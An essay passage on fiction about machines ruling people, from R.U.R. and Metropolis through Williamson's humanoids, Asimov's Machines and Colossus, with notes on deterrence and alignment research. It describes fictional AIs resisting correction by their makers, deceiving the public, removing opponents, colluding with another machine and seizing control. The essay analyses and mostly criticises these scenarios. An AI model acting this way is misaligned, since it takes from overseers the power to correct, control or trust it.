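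At each stage, the robot in Metropolis does what some person wants. Fredersen loses control of it to its inventor, Rotwang, who hates him over a woman they both loved and has made the robot obey only his own orders. Fredersen wants the workers to turn violent so that he has an excuse to use force, and he even orders the foreman to open the gates of the main power plant to them, but he doesn't expect the danger to his own son.

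*Metropolis* is therefore not a story of machine takeover, because no machine governs the city and Fredersen is still its master at the end. It is not a machine revolt either, since the rebels are people attacking machines. Lang never gives the robot an aim that conflicts with Rotwang's, though its laughter leaves some doubt, because it laughs while the city falls apart and again on the bonfire, as though it enjoyed the destruction for its own sake.

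*Metropolis* is about people using a machine to manipulate other people. The robot succeeds because it looks like Maria, whom the workers trust, and they cannot tell who is directing it. People also use machines against other people in *R.U.R.*, where reports from Madrid describe a government using robot infantry to put down a rebellion. Robots that could never disobey would not have carried out the massacre at the end of Čapek's play, but they would still have fired on the crowd in Madrid and served Rotwang's purposes.

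### A warning about machines or a play about labour

People argued about the meaning of *R.U.R.* from the start. A New York reviewer in 1922 called it a satire on "our mechanized civilization" (quoted in Blackbird's *Producer's Note*, 2022). On 21 June 1923 a London theatre held a public debate with G. K. Chesterton, Bernard Shaw and the politician Commander Kenworthy. *The Spectator* (1923) reported that Chesterton thought the play was about industry and capitalism, while Kenworthy saw it as a lesson on the madness of war.

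Čapek answered in the *Saturday Review*, describing *R.U.R.* as a comedy of science in which "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands". This supports reading the play as a warning. But he also complained about the attention critics gave to the robots, and wrote that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *RUR*.

Čapek was blunter in a newspaper column of June 1935, published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996). He wrote that his robots were a product of chemistry and rejected with horror the idea that life or rebellion could ever awaken in cogwheels. So he can hardly have meant to warn that metal machines would wake up. His warning seems closer to Busman's point about demand, that people can build an industry that none of them can stop. Klíma, in *Čapek’s Modern Apocalypse*, instead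 emphasizes Domin as the type of person who wants to remake the world all at once, and contrasts him with Alquist, who would rather lay one brick.

Readers who see *R.U.R.* as a play about slavery start from the robots' position. The firm sells the robots, and its managers find the idea of paying them wages funny. In "Enslaved Minds", a chapter of *AI Narratives* (2020), Kanta Dihal even argues that an AI might be justified in resisting enslavement, according to Henrickson. In another chapter, Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas trace the idea back to Homer, whose mechanical servants rank between tools and human beings.

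Čapek's Czech supports this reading better than the first translation does. Kinyon points out that the robots' manifesto comes from their first "racial" organisation, a term the translators changed to "International". Bolton notes that in May 1920, a few months before the play appeared, Čapek described machines as slaves of iron that made human slaves unnecessary.

But slavery explains the robots' grievance better than it explains the massacre. Radius complains that people are less capable than robots and do nothing except give orders, not that they are cruel, and he wants to give the orders himself. Kinyon reads him through the philosopher Hegel, for whom a master needs someone else to recognise him as master. By having the humans killed, Radius destroys the only people whose recognition he wanted. She also compares him to Čapek's portraits of communist leaders, who speak for the group while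 seeking power for themselves. The robots under him go straight back to work, so the revolt hardly frees them.

If R.U.R. is a warning about machines, the managers were wrong to let robots become irritable and to give them guns, and stricter control would have helped. If it is about slavery, they were wrong to manufacture and sell beings that might come to want their freedom, and stricter control would have made that wrong worse. Neither objection would apply to a worker with no wishes, which young Rossum believed he had designed. The cramp was evidence that he might have been mistaken, and the managers had a standing order to destroy any robot that showed it.

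### What the pulp magazines kept

People began to picture the robots as metal almost at once. In an October 1922 review, reprinted in Blackbird (2022), Heywood Broun defined a robot as "a mechanical man". By 1935 Čapek had read about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots, driven by electromagnetic waves, trample the world, and he declared himself defeated.

American pulp magazines made machine rebellion a stock plot. In Edmond Hamilton's *The Metal Giants* (*Weird Tales*, December 1926), a scientist builds an artificial brain, which builds enormous metal machines and attacks nearby towns. *The Revolt of the Machines*, by Nat Schachner and Arthur Leo Zagat (*Astounding Stories*, July 1931), is set in a society closer to Čapek's. Machines do the world's work, idle aristocrats own them, and the lower class works only an hour or two a day, but the rebel is a single master machine that controls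 all the others.

These stories kept the servant who turns on its maker but dropped most of Čapek's explanation for the revolt. His robots are highly intelligent for decades without wanting anything, and they become dangerous only after people have armed them, come to depend on them and altered a few of them. In the pulp stories a machine acquires a mind and soon turns on people, as if hostility came with intelligence. Schachner and Zagat added an idea Čapek had not used, a central machine whose defection brings all the others with it. This machine is more like the defence computers of later fiction than Čapek's factory workers are. Isaac Asimov, who began writing robot stories in 1939, was tired of the formula and gave his robots built-in rules against harming people.

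## Machines that rule for human good in Williamson and Asimov

Machine guardianship is rule by machines that act for what they understand to be the good of the people they rule. Unlike the robots that revolt in *R.U.R.*, these machines have no grievance against their makers and no wish to be masters. They do not malfunction, and they take control because they conclude that obeying their makers' basic instruction requires it. The two best-known cases, a horror story and a story that ends hopefully, appeared three years apart in the same American magazine.

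### The humanoids' directive

Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, edited by John W. Campbell, and Moskowitz reprinted it in *Doorway Into Time*. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds a new shop offering small, graceful black robots called humanoids. Each wears a name plate inscribed "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm," which the humanoids call the Prime Directive. They come from a distant planet, Wing IV, where a single great brain controls them all.

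At first the humanoids offer every household a free trial and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for permanent service, without using force. One of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his humanoid has told him he needn't work any more. The bank calls in Underhill's loans, humanoids replace its cashiers and assist the judges, and soon a court order sends a crew of them to demolish his shop. Underhill refuses to sign, but his wife Aurora has accepted the trial, so the humanoids stay in the house.

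The humanoids impose every restriction to protect people from harm. They start by preventing accidents. They plan to take over all driving, and they have removed Aurora's kitchen knives and needles and piled up Underhill's tools for disposal. When he asks sarcastically whether the children may have wooden blocks, a humanoid replies that wood is hard and splinters, and offers plastic ones. Bathroom taps and windows work only for humanoids, since someone might drown or jump. The humanoids then turn to slower harms and take away Aurora's sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. They remove her novels because the characters are unhappy and in danger. On other planets they have forbidden science, since laboratories can produce dangerous things.

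Most of these steps have a sensible reason on their own, since knives, for example, do cut people. But the directive doesn't let people choose to accept any level of risk, so any risk justifies intervention. People also lose things that the humanoids haven't banned. Underhill's daughter Gay dreams of being a musician, and the humanoids teach her well, but she gives up the violin because she knows she'll never play as well as they do.

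The directive also tells the humanoids to obey, and in small matters they do, as when Underhill sends one for a doctor. But when Aurora asks in tears whether the family can ever get rid of them, the humanoid beside her answers that their function is to serve all men forever. Williamson never ranks the duties, but whenever guarding people conflicts with obeying them, the humanoids guard.

### Why the inventor cannot change it

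An old man named Sledge, who lodges above Underhill's garage, turns out to have invented the humanoids. One of his discoveries had led to a war that killed almost everything on Wing IV, and he lost his faith in people. He decided to build machines that nobody could ever use for war or crime. Politicians and adventurers wanted machines without such limits to help them loot other planets, so he fled to an empty continent and finished the work there. He made the directive the basis of the central brain's circuits and designed the brain to protect the directive from human interference.

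Sledge exempted himself from the humanoids' control, so they could not hinder him, touch him or enter his home unless he asked. For years he was content, until a stranger broke into his office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids overpowered the man and operated on his brain, and the man woke up smiling, with no memory of the attack. They told Sledge that many people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy under the directive. He toured the planet, found people with nothing left to do, and went to rewrite the directive. The humanoids ignored his exemption, kept him away from the crucial circuits and deported him. They said his wish to alter the directive made him as dangerous as anyone else.

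Sledge therefore fails for the same reason the looters would have failed. He gave the brain no way to distinguish wise changes from wicked ones, so it resists them all. To allow only the wise ones, he would have needed someone to judge them, and when he built the brain he trusted nobody to do that.

With Underhill's help, Sledge builds a weapon to destroy Wing IV from more than a hundred light-years away. It fails because the humanoids have shielded their brain with a technique they learned from the would-be assassin. They knew about the weapon all along and let Sledge finish it because they can use the same process to generate power. When Sledge collapses, a humanoid stands by without helping him, because his exemption applies again now that the danger is over. He has to give it up to get treatment. The next day he is cheerful, with a bandaged head, and a humanoid says a brain tumour had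 made him imagine he was their creator. Underhill knows this is a lie, but on the drive home he assures the humanoid at the wheel that he is perfectly happy and won't need an operation.

The surgery makes the humanoids' rule almost impossible to criticise from inside. The humanoids exist to make people safe and happy, and the people they have operated on sincerely say that they are safe and happy.

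### What prompted the story

In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson said he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb made it seem that inventions made with the best intentions might end in disaster. He had also abandoned a story about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand gravity, heat and radiation that would hurt a man. Rereading that fragment made him feel that people are inferior to machines in many ways. In his notes, he described the theme as the perfect machine proving perfectly destructive.

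Williamson recognised another source for the story only much later. He spent his first three years on an isolated ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother, afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, kept him in a crib for too long. He told McCaffery that this left him with a deep distrust of benevolent protection from people he could not hate because he loved them. The bomb explains Sledge, the scientist whose discovery ruins a planet, but Williamson's childhood seems to better explain the humanoids, who never wish anyone ill.

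### Asimov's safeguards

Isaac Asimov wanted to write about robots that people had no reason to fear. In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) complained that science fiction had worn out a single plot, in which people create robots and the robots destroy them. He traced it from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* through *R.U.R.*, and he resented its moral that some knowledge is best left alone. He argued that engineers would surely build safeguards into robots, just as knives have hilts and pressure cookers have safety valves. Characters in his stories who insist that harmless robots are deadly have what he called a "Frankenstein complex".

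His safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, first set out explicitly:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Even in that first story, the Laws cause trouble. A robot on Mercury gets stuck in a loop because an order sends it towards a pool of selenium while its unusually strong Third Law drives it away from the danger there.

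Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* finds the same basic rules in Asimov's Laws and Williamson's directive. This is broadly right, and the two are most alike in the First Law's clause against allowing harm through inaction. A robot that applied that clause as thoroughly as the humanoids apply theirs would also have to confiscate Underhill's tools, and the Second Law would not let him stop it. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, reads Williamson's story as a look at Asimov's benevolent robots from a different angle. Williamson mentioned no debt to Asimov when McCaffery asked about the story's origins, but the story still works as a reply to Asimov's point about hilts and safety valves, because the humanoids' safeguard is what enslaves people.

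### The errors in "The Evitable Conflict"

"The Evitable Conflict", in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), applies the First Law to the whole world. Four giant computers, called the Machines, plan the economies of the planet's four Regions: the East (which has half the population), the Tropics, Europe and the North. War, famine and unemployment are over. But Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried by some small failures and consults the robot psychologist Susan Calvin. There is too much steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have missed their targets, and a food plant at Tientsin in China has laid off workers.

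No human understands the Machines well enough to check their calculations, because engineers used one artificial brain to design a more complicated one and repeated this about ten times. When Byerley's staff asked a Machine to explain the steel figures, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation."

Byerley visits the officials in charge of each Region, and none of them is much concerned. But he notices that several people involved in the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men, mostly Northerners, who resent taking instructions from the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit them. He plans to ban the Society and keep its members out of responsible jobs.

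Calvin tells him this is impossible. If an executive tends to disobey, his disobedience becomes part of the Machine's data, and its next answer allows for it. She concludes that the Machines intend the errors, and asks who has suffered from them. Vrasayana, an Eastern factory owner, went out of business because a Machine approved a more efficient rival in the same city and never warned him. Villafranca, an engineer on the canal, lost his post over a miscalculation that he swore the Machine had given him. The Northern company at Almaden is selling its mines. All of them had links to the Society.

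She then explains that because the Machines serve everyone at once, their First Law has become "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." Economic disruption harms humanity, and destroying the Machines would disrupt the economy more than anything else, so their first concern is to preserve themselves. They are quietly removing the people who threaten them. They won't admit this because the knowledge would hurt people's pride, which is also a harm.

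The original First Law protects Vrasayana from injury, but changing "a human being" to "humanity" allows a Machine to injure him if enough other people benefit. Calvin says that a Machine can do only minimal harm to anyone, and Vrasayana does find another, less well-paid job. But how much harm counts as minimal depends on what the Machines think humanity needs. Calvin accepts that they may decide on a farming society with a smaller population, or a rigid caste system, and lead people there without telling them.

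Calvin's evidence is also thin. She calls her explanation a guess based on a lifetime's work with robots. Three badly run businesses and one evasive answer would also fit a Machine hiding a real fault. Asimov clearly wants readers to believe her, but she never gives Byerley a good answer when he asks how he can take a chance on her being right.

### Where the two stories part

The machines in the two stories are more alike than the endings suggest. The humanoids say that they "cannot injure any human being, unless to prevent greater injury to another", and Calvin says nearly the same of the Machines. Both groups defend themselves for people's sake, get rid of opponents, deceive the public and cannot be overruled.

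The humanoids and the Machines differ first in whom they protect. The humanoids protect each person from every harm, so they have to be in every home. The Machines protect humanity as a whole and can do so by running the economy, so they have no reason to interfere with Aurora's sewing.

The Machines and the humanoids also define harm differently. The Machines count wounded pride as an injury, so they let people keep their jobs and the belief that they are in charge. The humanoids see the wish to be in charge as a symptom and treat it with surgery. The Machines' rule is much gentler, but it works only while people don't know about it, and Calvin reveals it to Byerley.

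The choice of main character matters too. Underhill loses his business and his tools, while Byerley keeps his office. Asimov's story would read much more like Williamson's if it were told from the point of view of Villafranca, who lost his career over a sum he believed he had copied correctly.

### A caretaker that leaves and a ruler that doesn't care

Campbell, who also wrote *Twilight*, had already imagined a ruling machine that leaves people for their own good. In his story *The Machine* (1935), an intelligent machine from another planet supplies everything that people on Earth need, and they have grown idle and begun to worship it, as its makers had. It decides that its help is ruining people and leaves them to feed themselves, and many die.

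Campbell's machine has a broader idea of the good than the humanoids, since it considers what people will be able to do in future as well as their present safety. But it still decides for them. Nobody votes for it to leave and end its guardianship. Leaving is the harshest thing it ever does, and a gradual withdrawal might have saved many lives. This suggests that even a ruler with a better understanding of human good would not be safe if the people affected still had no say.

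Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965) depicts a machine takeover without guardianship. A computer called Alpha 60 runs a city by logic to maintain order, with no evident concern for the people who live there. Human officials carry out much of the work, which includes removing words for feelings from the dictionary and executing people for illogical behaviour, including a man who wept when his wife died.

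The two kinds of rule may look alike to the people living under them, though. People in Alphaville repeat a stock phrase to say that they are very well, much as Underhill says he is happy so that he won't be operated on. Residents who are afraid to complain, or have lost the words for it, can't tell from their neighbours' answers whether their ruler is kind. The defence computer in *Colossus* also claims to rule for peace, so a ruler's stated purpose is weak evidence of which kind it is.

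### A good goal taken literally

*With Folded Hands* contains an argument that doesn't depend on its robots or its invented physics. Suppose people give a very capable machine a good goal, such as keeping everyone safe. A short statement of the goal will leave out other things people value. If the machine pursues the goal without limit, it will sacrifice those things whenever they get in the way. Almost everything people do involves some risk, so the machine has a reason to control almost everything. It also has a reason to resist people who try to stop it or rewrite its goal, because they are obstacles to that goal. If it is powerful enough, it will succeed, and no step in the argument requires the machine to be malicious or faulty.

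Alignment researchers worry about a related danger. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn that AI agents may pursue goals their operators never specified, including self-preservation, and that people could permanently lose control of them. Calvin's Machines illustrate this, since their concern for humanity leads them to put their own survival first. Bengio and colleagues suggest building systems that explain the world without acting in it. Sledge's central brain would have been much less dangerous if it could only give advice, but then it could not have cleared the ruins of Wing IV.

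A machine clever enough to run a planet could understand what its maker meant and still not act on it. The humanoids surely understand Sledge. When he goes to rewrite the directive, they know that he wants it changed, but they stop him because they follow the directive and not his wishes. Engineers therefore have to build a machine that both understands their wishes and is guided by them.

The objection is stronger against the idea that anyone would build a machine around a single sentence. Developers now train language models, AI systems that learn to predict text, on vast amounts of human writing and then on people's judgements of their answers. Such a system learns what people ordinarily mean by "harm", including that a wooden block is a reasonable toy. The danger of an overly literal reading is therefore smaller than Williamson's story suggests. A system might still resist correction,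 because even a subtle goal can be wrong, and a system pursuing it may have reason to protect it.

Putting obedience first would not have fixed Sledge's rule, because the adventurers who wanted to loot other planets would have welcomed robots that obeyed them above all else. A better solution would have been a rule that many people could change together through an open procedure. Sledge never considered this, since he worked alone and gave an exemption only to himself.

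### Whether their rule would be better than ours

In the boldest reply, Calvin accepts that the Machines have taken over and welcomes it. When Byerley objects that mankind has lost its say in its future, she answers, "It never had any, really." People, she argues, were always at the mercy of the weather, the fortunes of war and economic forces they didn't understand. The Machines understand these forces, and they have ended war.

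For a family that would otherwise starve, the end of famine is surely worth more than a say in steel production. Even the humanoids look better by that standard, since they rebuilt a planet that human beings had destroyed. Sledge says that the futility he saw under them was worse than war and death, but he lived for his work, and people who had lost their children in a war might well disagree. Williamson told McCaffery that total freedom can be as dangerous as total control.

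Calvin exaggerates how little control people had. They often failed to prevent wars and slumps, but they could study what had gone wrong, argue about it and try something else. Unlike a drought, the Machines take jobs away from people who oppose them, and they hide their reasons, so people can no longer learn from mistakes or discover that the Machines have made one.

Calvin also assumes that the Machines know what is good for humanity, and Asimov gives a reason to doubt this earlier in the same story. The official in charge of the Northern Region explains that expert buyers still grade cotton by touch because they can't say exactly what they notice, so nobody can give the Machine the data. People are no better at saying what makes a life worth living. If the Machines cannot yet grade cotton, Calvin has little reason to be confident that they know whether humanity would be happier in cities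 or on farms.

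## Command that cannot be taken back in Colossus

Calvin's Machines keep their power because hardly anyone knows they have it, but the computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) announces its rule to the whole world. People still can't get rid of it because its builders made it impossible to switch off, thinking this would make everyone safer. This is a clear case of irrevocable delegation, which means handing a decision to a machine in a way that no one can reverse.

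Jones (1918–1981) was a British author whose first novel was *Colossus*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jones, D F* repeats a claim that he served as a Royal Navy commander throughout the Second World War. Joseph Sargent's film of the novel, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, opened in New York in May 1970 according to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, although The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* dates it to 1969. The film keeps most of Jones's plot but changes who dies and how the story ends.

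### How Colossus takes control

The novel is set in the 1990s in the United States of North America. Professor Charles Forbin and his team have built Colossus, a vast computer inside the Rocky Mountains, to run the country's nuclear missiles. Forbin has doubts about giving a machine so much power, but the President has none and is glad to be rid of the burden. In a speech that Kirkus Reviews (1967) quotes, he announces a deep cut in the armed forces and declares that since eight o'clock that morning the defence of the free world "has been the responsibility of a machine". Once Colossus is running, nobody can reach it. In the film, it has its own nuclear reactor, a radioactive moat, and more than 100,000 sensors and communication devices that monitor signals all over the world.

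Colossus soon reports that there is another mechanism like itself (in the film, "There is another system"). The Soviet Union then reveals Guardian, a computer with the same job. Each machine asks for a link to the other, and both governments agree. The computers begin with multiplication tables. In the film they reach calculus in less than an hour, and Forbin finds a new statement about gravitation in the printout. Soon the computers are using a language that no human can read. The two leaders, worried that the machines are trading military secrets, cut the line.

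Both computers demand the link back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and neither machine will stop the missiles until the link is restored. In the novel the leaders give in and the computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions kill thousands of people. In the film Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the one heading for the Soviet Union destroys a Siberian oil complex and a nearby town. As Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out, the film's Soviet engineers say they were already trying to reconnect Guardian and ran out of time, so the missile punishes people who were doing what the computers wanted. Both governments lie to the public. The Americans say a test missile went off course, and the Soviets blame a meteorite.

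Colossus and Guardian then tap the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and they order Soviet agents to kill Guardian's designer because they no longer need him. Colossus still needs Forbin, so it watches him day and night through cameras and microphones. Forbin pretends that his colleague Cleo Markham is his lover, and Colossus lets them be alone in the bedroom, where she passes on messages from the rest of his team.

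Forbin reasons that engineers can reach the missiles even though he can't reach the computer, so the two governments start secretly disabling the warheads during routine maintenance. In the film, the engineers expect to need three years to fit every missile with a fake trigger. Then Colossus orders both countries to point their missiles at the nations it doesn't yet control. It can launch missiles but can't aim them, so people have to do this by hand. This gives the engineers an excuse to open the silos much sooner. Meanwhile, some programmers in the film try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, and it has them executed.

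Colossus knows about the sabotage all along. In the film it goes on television to offer the world "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death", in the wording of All The Tropes' *Colossus*, and then explodes two missiles in their silos. In the novel it sets off a warhead that engineers have tampered with, and a Soviet missile destroys Los Angeles as punishment. It also orders an even larger computer built, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film, and the residents have to leave.

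Colossus tells Forbin that he will come to love it. The film ends with his answer, "Never!", and the novel adds one more word, "Never?" Speculiction's *Review of Colossus by D.F. Jones* (2026) at first found the novel's ending forced and abrupt, but then decided that Jones had followed his idea to its logical conclusion. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), the second book of the trilogy, people do get rid of Colossus, but they need help from Mars to do it.

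One person in the film seems pleased with Colossus. In CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), Keith Roysdon points out a boy in the crowd at the broadcast who is wearing a T-shirt with Colossus's logo, and notes that somebody must be making and selling the shirts. Roysdon compares the boy with people who embrace AI today. The comparison is loose, since people today can still cancel their subscriptions, but the boy suggests another obstacle to ending Colossus's rule, which is that some people would want to keep the computer even if Forbin found a way to shut it down.

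### Why it has no off switch

Sci-fi Interfaces finds most of the film believable, given a machine with general intelligence, but does not believe engineers would make Colossus impossible to unplug. The review asks, "Who thought this was a good idea?" Someone who took nuclear deterrence seriously might have. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making retaliation certain enough that no one dares to start one, and the case for a sealed machine follows from that in a few steps.

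Deterrence requires an enemy to believe that retaliation will come. Human leaders have trouble convincing anyone of this, because firing back saves no one once the enemy's missiles are in the air. A president might refuse to kill millions of people for nothing, or might already be dead. A machine that always retaliates removes this doubt, but the doubt returns if anybody can turn it off. An enemy could bribe or blackmail that person, or count on their mercy. So nobody can be allowed to turn it off, including the president and the engineers.

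The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can sometimes strengthen their position by giving up the freedom to back down, like an army that burns the bridge behind it. On this reasoning, the lack of an off switch is the purpose of Colossus's design.

The film's President also has a less strategic motive. He says that "the buck stops with Colossus", which relieves him and all later presidents of the heaviest decision in the job. O'Keefe, in *Weather Watch*, calls his wish to give up responsibility "a real warning sign". She is right, because a leader who wants to be free of a decision is unlikely to look hard for flaws in the argument for handing it over.

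The argument is flawed because deterrence needs retaliation to be likely enough, not certain. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* from an attack, would lose *L* if the victim fired back, and thinks the chance of retaliation is *p*. On average, the attacker comes out ahead only if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. If losing its own country would be a hundred times as bad for the attacker as the prize is good, any chance of retaliation above 1% should be enough to deter it. Raising the chance from 90% to 100% adds very little deterrence, and it means nobody can stop a mistake.

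A defender of the sealed machine could answer that attackers don't calculate so coolly, and may put the chance of retaliation near zero when the country retaliating would risk its own cities to protect an ally. This is a serious objection because Colossus defends the whole "free world". But states have found other ways to make retaliation believable. Submarines that the enemy can't find will survive a first strike, so their government doesn't have to decide in minutes. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

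Guarding against bribery or panic also does not require a command that nobody can ever withdraw. A government could keep a switch that takes a month to work and needs the consent of many people. Such a switch would be useless to a blackmailer in the middle of an attack, but the government could use it to correct a bad design in peacetime. An enemy might still apply pressure during that month, though other people would have the same time to resist it.

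The biggest flaw in the argument for giving a machine irrevocable command is that it covers only retaliation and gives no reason to let the machine fire when nobody has attacked. Deterrence also depends on a promise that a country will be safe if it does not attack, and Colossus breaks that promise with its first missile. The film's President tells reporters that the machine cannot act unless there is a threat. But Colossus decides what counts as a threat, and cutting a line that lets it watch the other side's missiles could well qualify.

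Once Colossus is in command, deterrence works against the people who built it. Colossus states what it will do if anyone interferes, does it, and can't be talked out of doing it again. Washington and Moscow give way for the same reasons an enemy would have. Colossus treats an American engineer who disables a warhead as a saboteur, just as it would a Soviet agent. Williamson's Sledge made a similar mistake when he built humanoids he could not stop.

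### The doomsday machine in Dr. Strangelove

Two years before Jones's novel, Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) used the same logic with a machine that has no mind. A mad American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has buried enough bombs to cover the earth in a radioactive cloud for 93 years. Computers will set them off if a nuclear bomb falls on Soviet territory or if anyone tries to disarm the system.

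Strangelove, the President's scientific adviser, explains that the machine frightens an enemy because its automatic, irrevocable decision process "rules out human meddling". He admires the idea but asks why the Soviets kept the machine secret, since a threat nobody has heard of can't deter anyone. The ambassador answers that the Premier was going to announce it on Monday. One bomber gets through, and the bombs go off.

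The phrase "Doomsday Machine" came from the American strategist Herman Kahn, who described the device as a thought experiment in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). It would be a terrifying and fairly cheap deterrent, but Kahn rejected it because, if it failed to deter, it would kill too many people too automatically. He also wanted a deterrent to be controllable, and sealing the machine gives up that control.

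Neither Kubrick's machine nor Colossus can be switched off, but the disasters have different causes. Kubrick's machine does precisely what its builders wanted, and the catastrophe comes from a human attack launched while the machine is still secret. Better programming wouldn't have helped. In *Colossus* no human attacks anyone. The machine has purposes that its makers didn't foresee, and they can't switch it off to stop it from pursuing them. Giving a machine command that can't be taken back is therefore dangerous even if the machine is entirely obedient, and a machine with a mind adds a further danger, since it can use that command for its own purposes.

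Colossus is also less deadly than the doomsday machine because it has a mind. The doomsday machine can only kill everyone, while Colossus can stop a missile in flight, accept a surrender and kill thousands instead of billions. People who had to live under one or the other would surely choose Colossus, which is partly why its offer of peace is hard to dismiss.

### The air-defence computers of the 1950s

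Computers helped run American defences well before Jones wrote his novel. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force paid for the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a system to defend North America against bombers. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed it and IBM built the computers. The first centre began operating in 1958, and more than twenty followed. Each had two computers that together weighed about 250 tons, with one running and the other ready to take over.

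Radar stations sent their readings to a centre by telephone line. The computer combined them into tracks and showed them on screens, where operators selected an aircraft by pointing a light-sensitive "gun" at its track. They judged whether it was hostile and chose what to send against it. The computer worked out a course and could transmit it straight to a fighter's autopilot or an unmanned missile.

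SAGE was therefore close to Colossus in one way, since a computer gathered the warnings and could steer the weapons. But SAGE was only semi-automatic, with people between the warning and the attack. Its task was to shoot down bombers over North America, and it could not launch a nuclear strike on another country. Colossus is roughly SAGE without the operators, armed with strategic missiles and sealed against entry. Jones's choice of site was also topical, because in 1966, the year of his novel, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command brought its new operations centre inside a Colorado mountain into full use.

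The history of SAGE is also an argument against sealing such a system. Its designers planned it as a defence against bombers, but by the time the network was complete the main danger came from ballistic missiles, which it could not stop. The Air Force was able to adapt parts of it, rely on other systems and finally close it in the 1980s. If the designers had sealed SAGE as Forbin sealed Colossus, the country would have had to keep a defence designed for the wrong weapon.

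*Colossus*, an essay on a University of Southern California site, argues that the film's critique has little force because its central idea is "so obvious and implausible". This is fair if it refers to a thinking machine, since no computer of 1970 was close to one. It is much less fair to the idea of handing command to a machine. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* needs only a sensor and a trigger, and engineers could have built something like it with the equipment they had.

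### Where Colossus gets its aims

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that in the film Colossus "develops ambitions of its own". If so, its ambitions are unexplained, as machines' ambitions were in the pulp stories, and Jones's readers would learn only that machines that wake up are dangerous, not why.

Colossus gives a different account, saying in a line quoted by Strange Horizons that its makers' object was to prevent war. On this reading, its purpose never changes, and its makers failed to see what that purpose would lead to. Human governments start wars, so a machine built to prevent all wars has a reason to control governments, much as the humanoids had a reason to control anything that might hurt someone. Colossus also seeks other things, such as better hardware and control of weapons. Sci-fi Interfaces lists these as examples of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines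 with very different goals can seek the same things because these help with almost any goal. The review adds that Forbin should have guarded against these aims from the start and seems strangely surprised.

This account is much better, but it has a gap. Forbin's team built Colossus to defend one alliance, which is a different aim from preventing war. A machine devoted to American defence would not fuse with a Soviet computer or let a Soviet missile destroy Los Angeles. At some point the United States stopped mattering to Colossus, and neither Jones nor Sargent shows how. Perhaps the builders assumed that a strong American defence would mean peace, so they had no reason to ask which aim the machine would keep if the two conflicted.

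Other details fit neither aim. New theories of gravitation don't prevent wars, and neither does the love that Colossus expects from Forbin. In the film, Colossus also promises a golden age of plenty and knowledge. It presents itself as a guardian and tells people they will lose only the emotion of pride, which Asimov's Machines had taken care to spare.

Sci-fi Interfaces tries to take the bargain seriously. Wars have killed between 150 million and a billion people, so a machine that considers only totals could accept a million deaths to end war. But that calculation depends on knowing which wars would otherwise have happened. Forbin's printouts show that Colossus is brilliant at mathematics and physics, but not that it can predict politics. The review points out that the Cold War ended without a machine dictator. People may have been lucky, but Colossus could have explained why it expected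 worse before it fired anything, and it never does.

### Why two enemies agree

Colossus and Guardian were built to threaten each other, yet they join forces within hours. Jones leads up to this by having them start with multiplication tables. They agree on all the mathematics, and soon on what to do with the world. But agreement about mathematics doesn't produce agreement about aims. American and Soviet physicists accepted the same equations throughout the Cold War, while their governments wanted different things.

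The alliance makes more sense as a bargain. If both machines want to prevent war, the greatest danger to that aim is the other machine's missiles, and joining forces removes it. Each also gains a hold over its own makers. The takeover would hardly work with only one computer, because Colossus's missiles point at the Soviet Union and alone it could threaten Washington with little beyond blowing up missiles in their silos, but Guardian's point at America. When the leaders cut the link, each machine fires at the other's country, and each government has to give way because of a weapon it doesn't control.

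But a bargain also needs trust, and Jones says little about where it comes from. Either machine might pretend to cooperate while planning a first strike. Two programs that could inspect each other's workings might be able to check for this in a way that heads of state can't, which would give them a practical reason to use a private language. They would still need similar aims to begin with, so two teams working in secret in rival countries would have to make the same mistake about what their machines should want. That is possible if both teams solved the same problem in the same way, but it is a large coincidence for the plot to depend on.

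People in the story at least know about the link, because both governments approve it. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported, in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", that supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating. Forbin's team could also have taken the simplest precaution and kept the line closed until they could read what passed along it. They open it out of curiosity about Guardian, and by the time they want to close it, the machines can punish them for doing so.

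### Who decides on a nuclear launch now

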